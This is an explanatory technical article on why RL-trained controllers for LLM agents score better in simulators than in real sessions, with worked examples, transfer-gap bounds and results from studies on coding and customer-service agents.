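# The gap between simulated and real-session results in reinforcement-learning policies for agent control

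## What is a policy for agent control, and what do its two scores measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, then repeatedly writes text or a command and gets the result back until something ends the run. A policy for agent control is the rule that chooses what happens next at each turn. Developers often look for this rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned them. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, a program that stands in for the live model, its tools, its users or its costs. The resulting policy has two scores: its average result in the simulator and its average result in real sessions. The transfer gap is the simulator score minus the real-session score.

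### One coding agent, turn by turn

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in SymPy, an open-source algebra library for Python. It reads the bug report, searches the code, opens some files, writes a patch and runs a test, which fails. It could keep editing the patch or discard it and try again. If the test had passed, it could submit the patch or test it further. By the thirtieth turn, its prompt contains every file it has opened, and because the model processes the whole prompt at each call, every further turn takes more compute. Cutting the context would reduce the compute needed, but might remove a line that matters later. Limiting the number of tool calls would also help. If the agent has been repeating the same steps for an hour, it may be sensible to hand the job to a person or stop.

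Without a controller, the language model makes all these choices in the same stream of text in which it writes the patch. A controller is a program around the model that takes over some of them. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, built one for SymPy. It decides when to run tests and when to stop, and it submits the patch itself. The searching and writing are left to the executor, an open-weights model called Qwen3.8-27B. Whether a controller acts or advises matters a good deal, because when an earlier version only suggested stopping, the executor followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

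Other controllers handle different choices. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a controller for coding agents that removes unnecessary tools and interrupts loops of repeated failure. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026) describes a controller that chooses among 729 combinations of six settings for each task: prompt style, tool use, memory of past runs, amount of planning, amount of verification, and a budget of two, four or six steps. The paper's deployment recipe also hands the task to a human when the controller's confidence is low.

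Vatsa and Eiers also worked on failed test jobs at Mozilla, where the controller can rerun the job, pay for a language model to read the error lines, mark the failure as intermittent, back out the code change, or escalate to a person. They turn the choice of action into an optimization problem by assigning each outcome a penalty. An escalation counts as fifteen minutes of a developer's time, an unnecessary backout as one hour, and a real fault that is missed as two hours.

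### The decision problem

The control problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

For the SymPy agent, a state might hold the last test result, the number of attempts so far and the step count. An action is one move, such as "run the tests". The transition function gives the probability of each next state: after this edit, in this state, the test passes six times in ten. The reward is a number that each step earns or costs, perhaps a small charge for tokens and a large credit for a solved issue. Adding up the rewards of a session gives its return, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 if later rewards should count for less. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and its score is the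 expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything relevant to the decision, which it rarely does in agent work. For example, nobody can tell from a session whether the patch is correct. When such facts are hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, and the policy has to work from observations or from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden fact.

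In agent control, "policy" can mean two different things. The first is a small controller around a fixed language model. In *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026), a controller for coding models, the model's parameters stay the same at every step, and only the controller's memory, skill library and selection rules change. The second is a language model that developers train by reinforcement learning, so that the model itself is the policy. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for such training, one action is all the text the model produces in a single call. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this kind of training, in which an agent acts many times and its surroundings change between actions, with older preference-based fine-tuning, in which an episode ended after one response.

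When a controller chooses among a few moves in a few dozen states, an algorithm can find the best possible policy in its simulator, and developers can compare the controller's score with that policy's. A language model can write any text in reply to any text, which leaves too many possible policies for an algorithm to find the best one. Its developers can report its simulator score, but usually not how far that score is from the best possible.

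### How a simulator produces an optimum

The simplest way to build a simulator is to write its rules by hand, such as which database entry changes when the agent calls a given function. A builder can also estimate probabilities by counting events in logs. Vatsa and Eiers used synthetic logs of a phone company's support cases, taken from a benchmark. In 750 of the 1,013 cases about picture messages, they found roaming switched off for a customer abroad, so they gave that fault a probability of 0.74. A third way is to train a model to predict the environment's response to an action, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does. Many simulators mix these methods.

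In an invented example, the SymPy agent has just written a patch. A correct submission earns 10 points and a wrong one earns none. Running a test deducts 1 point, and starting a fresh attempt deducts 2. From logs, the builder has calculated that 60% of patches pass their test, and treats a pass as proof that the patch is right. Submitting the patch untested is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The builder compares this with the value of testing first.

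Dynamic programming answers this by working backwards from the ends of the session. The value V of a state is the best expected return from there on, and it satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the best move is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value afterwards. A passed patch is worth 10, since the agent can submit it. A failed patch is worth at least 6 − 2 = 4, since the agent can try again and submit. Testing is therefore worth at least −1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.6. This raises the value of trying again, which in turn raises the value of testing to 6.84. As the calculation is repeated, the value of testing converges to 7. This procedure is called value iteration, and 7 is the theoretical optimum of this simulator. The policy that reaches it tests every patch, retries after each failure and submits after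 the first pass.

A deterministic simulator has no such probabilities, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose the builder replays one logged session in which the first patch was wrong and the second right. The best policy discards the first patch, writes the second and submits it untested, for −2 + 10 = 8 points. Testing is never worth the points it loses, because the result is fixed in advance. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), which trains language models as agents, also defines its transitions as deterministic. That assumption is reasonable for a program that executes commands on a database, but not for a customer, who may respond to the same action in different ways.

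According to Vatsa and Eiers, value iteration finds an optimal policy when the states contain everything the decision depends on, costs add up over steps, at least one policy is certain to finish the task, and never finishing has infinite cost. Even then, the policy is optimal only "for the estimates", meaning the probabilities and costs that someone supplied.

Whether a policy is optimal also depends on what it can observe. The same paper describes a simulated coding agent with 46 reachable states, scored by minutes of work per task, where fewer is better. A table computed by dynamic programming over the observed states took 29.94 minutes per task, compared with 32.2 to 33.0 when a language model chose each move. But a controller that tracked a belief about the hidden facts needed only 27.9 minutes, and one with direct access to those facts needed 18.82. A claim that a policy is optimal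 should therefore specify what the policy could observe. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote this simulated world, including its probabilities, so there is no real counterpart in which to score the table.

### Why people simulate

Paul trained his controllers in live runs, and his experience is a decent argument for simulators. His local model completed about 2.7 episodes a minute however many jobs he started at once. At that rate, 100,000 episodes, a modest number in reinforcement learning, would take 26 days, while a simulator with a few dozen states runs them in seconds or minutes. With a faster hosted model, he gave two learning controllers 300 episodes per run on tool-use tasks. They levelled off at 61 to 65% success, while a fixed prompt he had optimized beforehand reached 96%. Paul attributes the controllers' lower success to having too few samples for 729 combinations. That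 is plausible, but the nearly flat learning curves are also consistent with the controllers having a lower maximum success rate.

Simulators are also safer. An untrained policy with live tools can issue refunds or delete files while it explores, and Da and colleagues cite the consequences of harmful actions as a main reason why training stays in simulators. A simulator can also present two policies with the same bug and the same failed test on the same turn, which is rarely possible in live sessions.

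How much a transfer gap matters depends on what the simulator is for. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) distinguishes two uses that he thinks researchers often confuse. A "digital twin" is a close replica of the real system, and the policy trained in it is deployed directly. A "vibe simulator" is a rough sketch for testing the learning pipeline, including how to collect data, which algorithm to run and how to evaluate the result. The policy trained in it is discarded, and the final policy learns from real data. Jiang came to the distinction while advising on a wireless network. He proposed a simulator, and his collaborator objected that modelling the reflection of radio waves would be an enormous project. It took them a while to notice that they meant different kinds of simulator.

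The transfer gap directly measures a digital twin's failure. It matters little for a vibe simulator, since nobody deploys the simulated policy, but the builder has to copy the real system's restrictions. If live exploration is off limits, the learner can't explore freely in the simulator either. Jiang doubts that digital twins are feasible wherever human psychology is involved, and that doubt applies to agents that serve people. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, on a coding model that the company trains by reinforcement learning, likewise reports from practice that the user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user.

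The τ-bench family of customer-service tests simulates both. In the original, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, an agent handles requests to a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and a language model plays the customer from written instructions that the agent can't see. The company's database is deterministic, since each tool is a Python function, while the customer's replies vary from run to run. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. A further measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. It has 114 standard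 tasks out of 2,285 possible ones. Tying the customer to the phone's state lowered the user simulator's error rate to 16%, from 40% in the retail domain. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, from March 2026, brings in a bank with 698 internal documents, spoken conversations, and corrections to older tasks. (In all these tests "policy" also means the company's written rules, which are not a policy in the reinforcement-learning sense.)

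### The two scores

Da and colleagues define the gap for a policy π that comes out of a simulator as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψ is any measure of performance, computed in the same way in the simulator (s) and in reality (r). The two terms are the simulator score and the real-session score. Where the measure is a cost, the sign turns round. The definition requires one policy and one measure, and a fair comparison also needs the same mix of tasks on both sides.

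We can now add a real-session result to the invented SymPy example. In pilot runs with the live agent, Vatsa and Eiers found that 15 of 45 passes on the agent's own test script were wrong. Suppose that 60% of patches pass in our example, as in the logs, and that a third of those passes are also wrong. If every patch that fails is wrong too, only 40% of patches are right.

| Policy | Simulator score | Real-session score | Transfer gap |
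|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the first patch untested | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Test once, submit on a pass, otherwise stop | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Test, retry until a pass, then submit | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The simulator's optimal policy has the largest gap, and in real sessions it does worse than submitting blindly. The builder counted passes accurately but misjudged what a pass was worth. The policy from the deterministic replay does even worse, scoring 8 points in its simulator and 2 in real sessions. A small gap doesn't show that a policy is good, since a policy can score equally badly in the simulator and in real sessions. A policy's real regret is a separate measure of how far it falls short of the best policy available for real sessions.

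With actual agents, it takes care to tell whether a number is a simulator score or a real-session score. A real session has a live executor, live tools and, where the task involves them, real users. Paul's study used live model calls, but its tool-use tasks ran against a mock customer database. He acknowledges this, though he also writes that nothing in the study is simulated. Vatsa and Eiers report that their controller around Qwen3.8-27B solved 109 of 114 tasks in their last main telecom test. The executor was live, but a language model played the customer and the phone was software, so the result is a simulator score for a phone company that wants to know how its own callers would fare.

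## Why can a policy be optimal in a simulator and do much worse in use?

If a simulator leaves out a failure that occurs in real sessions, precautions against that failure only lower the score in the simulator, so the optimal policy takes none. How much worse that policy does in real sessions depends more on which actions score too high in the simulator than on the simulator's overall accuracy.

### A task with ten steps

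An invented task gives 1 point if all ten steps succeed and 0 otherwise. In the simulator, every step succeeds. In real sessions, each step independently fails with probability 0.05. Policy A never checks its work. Policy B loses 0.01 points for checking each step, but it always detects a failure and can then retry once without losing more points.

In the simulator, A scores 1.00, which is optimal because no policy can earn more than the full reward. B also completes every task but loses 0.01 for each of its ten checks, so it scores 0.90. In real sessions, A needs ten successes in a row, so it scores 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. B fails a step only if both the attempt and the retry fail, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so it scores 0.9975¹⁰ − 0.10 = 0.875. A policy that checks only five of the steps scores between the two.

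| Policy | Simulator score | Real-session score | Transfer gap | Real regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: check all ten steps | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Check five steps | 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.236 | 0.161 |
| A: never check | 1.00 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.277 |

A learner that starts by checking everything and gradually drops these checks moves down this table. Each dropped check raises its simulator score and lowers its real-session score, so a developer who watches only the training curve sees steady progress and misses the decline.

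The ranking reverses because a check, such as running the tests in the replayed SymPy session, can only lower a policy's score in a simulator where nothing can fail. The same is true of asking for confirmation, making a backup before a deletion, or handing over to a person if the simulator contains none of the problems these steps guard against.

A's score drops by 0.401 between the simulator and real sessions, but only part of that comes from choosing the wrong policy. A developer who deployed B would also end up 0.125 below the simulator's optimum, because the real task is harder: the ten checks cost 0.10, and steps that fail twice cost the other 0.025. The remaining 0.277 is A's real regret. (The parts add up to 0.402 because of rounding.) In general, for the policy that is optimal in the simulator,

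transfer gap = (simulator optimum − best real-session score) + real regret

Choosing a better policy can recover at most the regret, which is 69% of the drop here. The difference in brackets can also be negative if real sessions offer opportunities that the simulator lacks. In that case, the regret can be large even when the transfer gap is small.

### How far apart can the two scores be?

The gap has a simple bound for tasks that give a reward only at the end. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, "the step succeeds" has probability 1 in the simulator and 0.95 in real sessions, so the distance is 0.05. Let *e* be the largest such distance at any step and *H* the number of steps, and suppose the highest possible reward is 1.

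We can compare the two scores by running a simulated session and a real one side by side with the same policy. As long as their histories are identical, the policy makes the same move in both. We can then draw both outcomes from a shared random number, so that they differ with probability at most *e* at each step. Over *H* steps, the chance that the sessions ever diverge is therefore at most *He*. Sessions that never diverge earn the same total reward, and those that do can differ by at most 1, so the two scores differ by at most *He*.

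For policy A, the bound is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, while the actual difference is 0.401. The bound is loose because 0.5 is the average number of failures per session, and some sessions have more than one. The actual difference equals the chance of at least one failure, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401.

Ahmed and Khalil (2026) prove a tighter version of the bound in *Memphis*, a study of a simulated task built from a model's real attempt to manage two workers. They add up the error at each step, weighted by how often the policy reaches that situation in real sessions, instead of multiplying the worst error by the number of steps. If a failure ended the session in our example, A would reach 8.03 steps on average, and 8.03 × 0.05 gives a bound of 0.401, which equals the actual gap. Ahmed and Khalil don't estimate the error at each step, so they don't calculate a bound on the gap in their own task.

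The problem is worse when a task gives rewards at every step, because one early mistake can reduce all the later rewards. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap for a retailer that uses a simulator of demand to set its stores' orders. The contribution of errors in predicted rewards to this bound grows in proportion to the number of periods, but the contribution of errors in predicted next states grows roughly with the square of that number.

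Such bounds become numerically useless as agent sessions get longer. With *e* = 0.05, *He* reaches 1, the largest possible difference, after twenty steps. If the steps include text, *e* itself is probably close to 1, since a simulated customer rarely words a complaint as a real one would. But most differences in wording affect neither the agent's next move nor the outcome. The bound is more useful for showing that accuracy matters in the situations the policy reaches.

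### When does a gap lead to the wrong choice?

A transfer gap that is the same for every policy doesn't change which policy ranks best. A simulator that added 0.30 to every score would still rank the best policy first. In the ten-step example, A leads B by 0.10 in the simulator, but A's transfer gap is 0.40126 and B's is only 0.02472. A's real regret is the difference between the two gaps minus its lead in the simulator: 0.40126 − 0.02472 − 0.10000 = 0.27654.

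Usually nobody knows the gap for each policy separately. Suppose we know only that no policy's two scores differ by more than *d*. Call the simulator's optimal policy S, and the best policy for real sessions R. The real-session score of R is at most *d* above its simulator score, which can't exceed the simulator score of S. That in turn is at most *d* above the real-session score of S. In symbols, with *s* for the simulator and *r* for real sessions,

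Jᵣ(R) ≤ Jₛ(R) + d ≤ Jₛ(S) + d ≤ Jᵣ(S) + 2d

The simulator's optimal policy therefore has a real regret of at most 2*d*. It reaches 2*d* only if the simulator overrates S and underrates R, each by the full *d*. In our example *d* is 0.401, so the bound is 0.803, nearly three times the actual regret. Parikh and colleagues also find that their retailer's regret is at most twice their bound on the gap.

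Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, extends this reasoning to controllers that influence the executor without choosing its actions. The controller announces a quality target and a subsidy for token costs. The executor then decides how much context to keep, how detailed a prompt to write and how much to use its tools. This is a Stackelberg game, the economic term for a game in which a leader commits first and a follower responds.

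Wang's transfer theorem bounds the controller's real regret by ε + 2δ, where ε is how far the trained controller falls short of the best one in the simulator and δ is the largest difference between a controller's simulated and real values. If training finds the exact optimum, ε is zero and the bound has the same form as 2*d*. The proof takes the same steps as ours.

But δ is harder to keep small than *d*. Our *d* compares one fixed policy in the simulator and in real sessions. Wang's δ compares a controller's value when the executor gives its best response, which may differ between the two. For example, a subsidy meant to make the executor keep more context might lead the real executor to call more tools. So a simulator can score every fixed pairing of controller and executor accurately and still give the wrong value for a controller. Wang doesn't estimate ε or δ, and warns against assuming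 they are small, because predicted and real results correlated too weakly in the experiments.

Because δ in the theorem is the worst error among the policies under consideration, a developer can lower it by ruling out policies that take the executor into states where the simulator is badly wrong. But the theorem measures regret against the best remaining policy, so it doesn't count any loss from ruling out a better one.

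*Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition under which the optimal policy in a simulator is also optimal in the real system. If the two systems have the same states and each has a unique optimal policy, those policies are the same if and only if, in every state, the same action has the highest value in both systems. The simulator's values can otherwise be wrong by any amount.

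A less accurate simulator can therefore lead a builder to choose the better policy. Suppose a second builder gives each of the ten steps a failure probability of 0.30, which is five times as far from the true 0.05 as the original simulator's zero. A now scores 0.028 in the simulator and B scores 0.289, so the builder correctly deploys B. Anand and colleagues conclude that developers who improve a simulator's accuracy are working on a proxy, and they propose adjusting the simulator to raise the real-session score of the policy it produces. They have validated the mathematics only on simple examples. Accuracy still matters, because a tiny *d* guarantees a tiny regret, but improving accuracy is an inefficient way to reduce regret if most of the errors don't affect the choice of policy.

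### Why does the winning policy score too high?

The simulator's errors so far have all been in one direction, but choosing the policy that scores best in simulation can produce a transfer gap even when the errors average out to zero.

Suppose a developer compares ten policies, each of which scores 0.60 in real sessions. Each policy's simulator score differs from 0.60 by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The ten simulator scores will average about 0.60, but the developer picks the policy with the highest. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the chosen policy's simulator score averages 0.60 + 1.54 × 0.10, or about 0.75. It still scores 0.60 in real sessions, so its transfer gap averages about 0.15. Its real regret is zero because all ten policies are equally good.

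Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the search covers more policies. The best of 100 such policies would score 0.85 on average in the simulator, and the best of 1,000 would score 0.92. None of them would score above 0.60 in use.

If the policies differ in true value, selection can also cause regret. For example, if one policy has a true value of 0.65 and another has 0.60, with the same errors as before, the worse policy scores higher in the simulator 36% of the time.

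More simulated runs don't help, because they average out only the random variation between sessions. The simulator's own errors shift a given policy's score by the same amount in every batch of runs, so scoring the winning policy again with new random seeds would give 0.75 again. The developer would need real sessions, or at least a second simulator whose errors are independent of the first one's.

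This calculation assumes independent errors, so it overstates the excess for similar policies, which tend to share their errors. A shared error raises or lowers all the scores together without affecting the choice. If the ten policies shared three quarters of the error variance, the winner's average excess would halve to about 0.08. Dynamic programming in effect compares every possible policy. With 46 states and two moves in each, there are 2⁴⁶ policies, about 70 trillion. Their scores all depend on the same few dozen estimates, so the excess is much smaller than 70 trillion independent draws would produce.

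Bellman's equation takes the highest of several estimated values in each state. When the estimates contain errors, the highest tends to be an overestimate, and the calculation passes the excess back to all the earlier states.

### What does "optimal for the estimates" guarantee?

Vatsa and Eiers state three propositions that separate what their solver can guarantee from what it can't. Proposition 1 is the guarantee described earlier, that value iteration finds an optimal policy for the estimates. Meeting some of its conditions takes deliberate design. For example, a budget shared between steps doesn't simply add up, so the state has to record how much remains. The ten-step simulator can meet every condition, and A is still the wrong policy to deploy, because the proposition doesn't cover how well the estimates match the world.

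Proposition 2 deals with states that group too much together. The authors' telecom controller records only the kind of problem, whether it's fixed, anything that prevents a fix, and the next check to make. Two conversations that took different routes to the same point share a state, and the controller treats them alike. To measure the harm, let Q\*(s, a) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the task after move *a*, given everything that has happened in conversation *s*. Suppose that, for every move, this cost differs by at most ε between any two conversations in the same state. (This ε is unrelated to Wang's.) A policy that chooses the move with the lowest average cost in each state then satisfies

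V^π(s₀) ≤ V\*(s₀) + 2ε · E[T]

where V^π(s₀) is the policy's expected cost from the start, V\*(s₀) is the lowest possible, and E[T] is the average number of decisions. With an ε of half a customer turn and twelve decisions, grouping adds at most twelve turns. The factor of two arises as it did for regret: the average can make the chosen move look up to ε too cheap and the best move up to ε too expensive.

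To see such a loss in the ten-step task, suppose that half the sessions concern a fragile codebase, where each step fails with probability 0.05, and half a sound one, where steps never fail. The session's history shows which codebase it is, but the controller's state leaves this out. Averaged over both, B scores 0.888 and A scores 0.799, so the controller always uses B. B is the better choice for the fragile codebase but scores 0.10 less than A on the sound one. Recording the codebase in the state would raise the average score by 0.05. Vatsa and Eiers suggest splitting a state if the conversations in it keep needing different moves, and merging two states if their conversations never do.

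By Proposition 3, many errors in the estimated probabilities add no penalty. The proposition applies when one yes-or-no fact is hidden and the choice is between moves that end the task. For the failed test jobs at Mozilla, the hidden fact is whether the code change has really broken something. Let *b* be the probability that it has. With the penalties given earlier, the average penalty is 2*b* hours for marking the failure as intermittent, 1 − *b* hours for backing out the change, and a quarter of an hour for escalating. Marking has the lowest average penalty when *b* is below 0.125, backing out when *b* is above 0.75, and escalating in between.

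If the controller estimates *b* as 0.3 and the true value is 0.5, it escalates, which is the right move at both values. If it estimates 0.8 and the true value is 0.7, the error is smaller but crosses the threshold at 0.75, so the controller backs out the change. That costs 18 minutes on average, when escalating would have cost 15. In general, the loss is at most the error in *b* times the largest difference between the slopes of the moves' costs. Here that limit is 0.1 × 3 hours, or 18 minutes, and the actual loss is 3 minutes.

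The choice between A and B also has a threshold, with B becoming the better policy once the failure probability of a step exceeds about 0.0106. The simulator's value of zero is below this threshold, and the true value of 0.05 is above it. An estimate of 0.02, though less than half the true rate, would still have led the developer to choose B. It therefore makes sense to find the thresholds and see which estimates lie near them before collecting more data.

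The proposition doesn't cover the small errors that build up over a long series of moves and ruin A, though. The thresholds also depend on the penalties. If the penalty for missing a real fault were ten hours instead of two, the lower threshold would fall from 0.125 to 0.025, and an estimate that had seemed safely below it could be above it.

### What if the policy never reaches the situation that matters?

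A builder can only estimate probabilities for situations that appear in the data. Coverage is how well the data include the situations that the tested policy reaches. The weighted bound from Ahmed and Khalil shows why coverage matters: a simulator can model refunds very badly without affecting the score of a policy that never issues one. Training tends to reduce coverage because the logs come from an earlier policy, and the new policy scores higher by acting differently.

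Ahmed and Khalil distinguish coverage error, which concerns situations that nobody has observed, from bias and estimation error. Bias occurs when the simulator departs from facts it was given, and an audit against those facts can find it. Estimation error occurs when the builder has seen a situation too few times to know its probabilities, and more observations of the same kind reduce it. Auditing the simulator against its own data can't reveal coverage error, because the missing situations aren't in that data.

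Vatsa and Eiers's rule for when to stop collecting data gives some protection. If the last *n* conversations contained no new state, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3/*n* of future conversations will reach one, which is 2% when *n* is 150. In their system, the language model takes over in any unseen state, which further limits the damage. But the rule assumes that future conversations resemble the collected ones, and a controller that acts differently from the logged agent may make them different. Even for a familiar state, the logs must also show what happens after the move the new policy makes there.

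Parikh and colleagues assume that the simulator was exactly right when its builder calibrated it and that the world has changed since. In their analysis, the operator can correct the simulator for the state-action pairs that the deployed policy visits, because new data on them keep arriving, but gets no data on the pairs it never visits. For example, a shopkeeper who sells out of the usual order can't tell whether a larger order would also have sold out.

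The changes that matter most are those that make a different action better than the one the policy takes in some state. Parikh and colleagues call such a change visible if the policy's own data are enough to work out the new best action, and invisible if they aren't. The change that hurts policy A in the ten-step task is visible. A developer who sees 59.9% of sessions succeed can work out that each step succeeds with probability 0.95, put that value into the simulator and solve it again to get the new optimum, B. The developer can do this even though A has never made a check, because they already know what a check does.

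In another case, the simulator has the correct failure rate of 0.05, but the checking tool was broken when the builder collected the data, so checks never found anything. A is optimal in this simulator, scoring 0.599 to B's 0.499. Someone then repairs the tool, and B would now score 0.875 in real sessions. A never calls the tool, so its real sessions still score 0.599, as the simulator predicts. The transfer gap is zero, but the real regret is 0.277.

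Recalibrating from A's sessions can't solve this. Parikh and colleagues show that if the operator updates each pair only from its own observations, a pair that nobody visits keeps the simulator's old value indefinitely. They call this lock-in. They also construct a case in which the neglected action improves by a fixed amount *D* in every period that the policy ignores it. If it catches up with the policy's usual action at time T₀, the regret after the final period T is at least

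D((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4

With *D* = 0.01 and T₀ = 10, the regret is about 20 points over 100 periods and about 90 over 200. It grows with the square of the time because the policy keeps losing reward and loses more each period. This case was built to show how bad lock-in can get; in the repaired-tool example, the regret is a steady 0.277 per session.

An agent can find an invisible change only by trying actions that seem wrong. If the world hasn't changed, those actions only lose reward, because no strategy can beat the simulator's optimal policy. Parikh and colleagues prove that any test able to detect such a change must lower expected reward in an unchanged world. In the ten-step task, a working tool reports a failure at 5% of steps, so a simple test needs 32 checks for an 80% chance of seeing at least one report. Those checks lose 0.32 points if the tool is still broken, but if it works,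 switching to B recovers that amount in two sessions.

One study compared several strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines. In scenarios where mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted widely in a way the policy's own sales data didn't show, small randomized trials earned a median of 72% more than the simulator's original policy. Recalibrating from the policy's own data earned 51% more. When nothing had changed, the trials lost about 1%. Constant exploration was much riskier, and one standard method lost 95% under the same unchanged conditions.

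These are simulated results about stocking machines, and agents may well be harder to track. The theory assumes that the world drifts by a limited amount in each period, but an agent's executor can change overnight when a provider updates the model. Wang lists model updates, new prompt templates and changed tool interfaces among the events that can invalidate a learned model of how the executor responds.

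## Which differences between a simulated step and a real one lower the score?

The most direct evidence would come from a controller that reaches the theoretical optimum in a deterministic simulator and also has a real-session score. No controller discussed here has both. The simulated coding agent with 46 states comes close, but its outcomes are random and it has no live counterpart. The available evidence comes from trials of controllers around live models and measurements of single errors.

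### Four kinds of difference

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors by the part of the Markov decision process they affect. In an observation gap, the policy receives different information in real sessions than in the simulator. In an action gap, it has different actions to choose from, or the real system executes the same action differently. In a transition gap, the same action in the same state leads to different next states. In a reward gap, covered in the next section, the simulator assigns the wrong value to a result. Da and colleagues had already used these four classes for reinforcement learning in general, and the newer paper applies them to language-model agents. The newer paper is a research agenda, so it offers few measurements.

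Its only measurements concern observation and come from an earlier study of tool calls in several languages. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of the open-weights model Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a field in Chinese where the tool expected English. A developer whose simulated customers all write in English would not see these errors.

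One could also call that failure an action gap, since the error is an invalid tool call. Liu and colleagues count it as an observation gap because the unfamiliar input causes the error. The category matters less than the fix, and here the builder would have to change the simulated customers' messages.

### When the controller misreads the session

A simulator can give the policy its state, but in a live conversation the controller has to infer the state from text. Vatsa and Eiers built a telecom controller that does this with a "reader", a set of simple rules that look for particular facts in messages and tool results. They compared its readings of 1,721 training conversations with logs that the agent never sees. The reader identified the kind of problem in 1,717 of the conversations, and on 95.7% of turns it was right about whether the problem was fixed. Of the phone checks it recorded,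 90% had happened, and it recorded 87.5% of the checks that happened.

These conversations averaged 17 agent turns. If errors about whether the problem was fixed were independent, just over half of the conversations would contain at least one. The errors probably cluster in a few confusing conversations, so the true share is likely lower.

Some misreadings are also much worse than others. If the reader misses a check, the controller repeats a question and wastes a turn or two. But if the reader records a check that never happened, the controller moves on and may leave a fault in place. That fails the task, because a customer's problem counts as solved only when every fault is gone. When the reader was wrong about whether the problem was fixed, it usually mistook a failure for a success, which is also the more harmful error.

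Such misreadings can lower a good policy's score considerably without making it the wrong choice. In the ten-step task from the previous section, policy B scored 0.875 because its checks caught every failure. If they missed one failure in ten, B would score 0.830, still far ahead of policy A, which never checks and scores 0.599. B would stay ahead until its checks missed about 69% of failures.

In telecom, reading the conversation mattered more than the order of the checks. Vatsa and Eiers built three controllers in turn and designed each new one to fix whatever had most often gone wrong with its predecessor. Out of 114 tasks, the first controller failed 20, the second 12 and the third 5. Vatsa and Eiers attribute most of the remaining failures to reading the conversation and carrying out steps. Their solver optimizes the order of the checks using fault rates and customer turns, but the order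 made little difference. On one set of 114 tasks, the second controller solved 102 with the solver's order, 103 with the order in the company's troubleshooting guide and 97 with a random one. A simulator that compared check orders but supplied the state directly would have left out most of what determined the score.

A reader that works well on logged conversations can also lose accuracy when the agent's behaviour changes. On the same 114 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B working alone never reached a controller state that was absent from the training conversations. Given a written checklist and allowed to reason before each reply, it reached such a state in 24 conversations. Changing only the prompt and settings was enough to produce the previous section's coverage problem in a live executor.

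### When the executor doesn't carry out the decision

For agents, Liu and colleagues use "action gap" mainly to describe cluttered tool sets, in which real tools overlap or have misleading names. A controller's action is also often a message to a language model, which may not follow it. This problem is closer to what roboticists call execution uncertainty, where a motor doesn't move exactly as commanded.

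The SymPy controller that suggested when to stop shows how large this error can be. Vatsa and Eiers forecast that it would save 42.4% of tokens. When they tested it on 20 issues with three runs each, only 6.5% of its suggestions were followed, and it saved 9.1%. When they then let the controller end the run itself, it saved 36.5%.

A suggestion only adds text to the executor's prompt, and the executor still chooses the next move. If it complies with probability *f*, then

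value of suggesting a stop = *f* × value of stopping + (1 − *f*) × value of carrying on

A simulator that treats the suggestion as a stop in effect sets *f*, the probability that the executor obeys, to 1. If *f* is 0.065 and responses are independent, a controller that repeated its suggestion at every step would need about ten steps for an even chance of being obeyed, and the executor would run all of those steps.

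Executing the decision removes this error, but it also prevents the executor from ignoring a bad decision. More than half of the 36.5% saving came from the 12 of 60 runs that stopped at the first step. Success was 40.0% with the executed stop and 43.3% without it, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 18.3 percentage points to a gain of 10.0. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the forced stops reduced the number of solved issues.

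How often an executor follows advice depends on the advice and the model. In telecom, Vatsa and Eiers put the computed policy into Qwen3.8-27B's prompt in increasing detail and compared this with executing the policy. They did not preregister most of these comparisons.

| How Qwen3.8-27B used the policy | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31 | 18.4 |
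| Checklist in the prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Checklist and the exact wording of every message | 99 | 19.4 |
| Checklist, with reasoning before each reply | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller executes the policy | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller executes it, with reasoning on the remaining turns | 112 | 0.76 |

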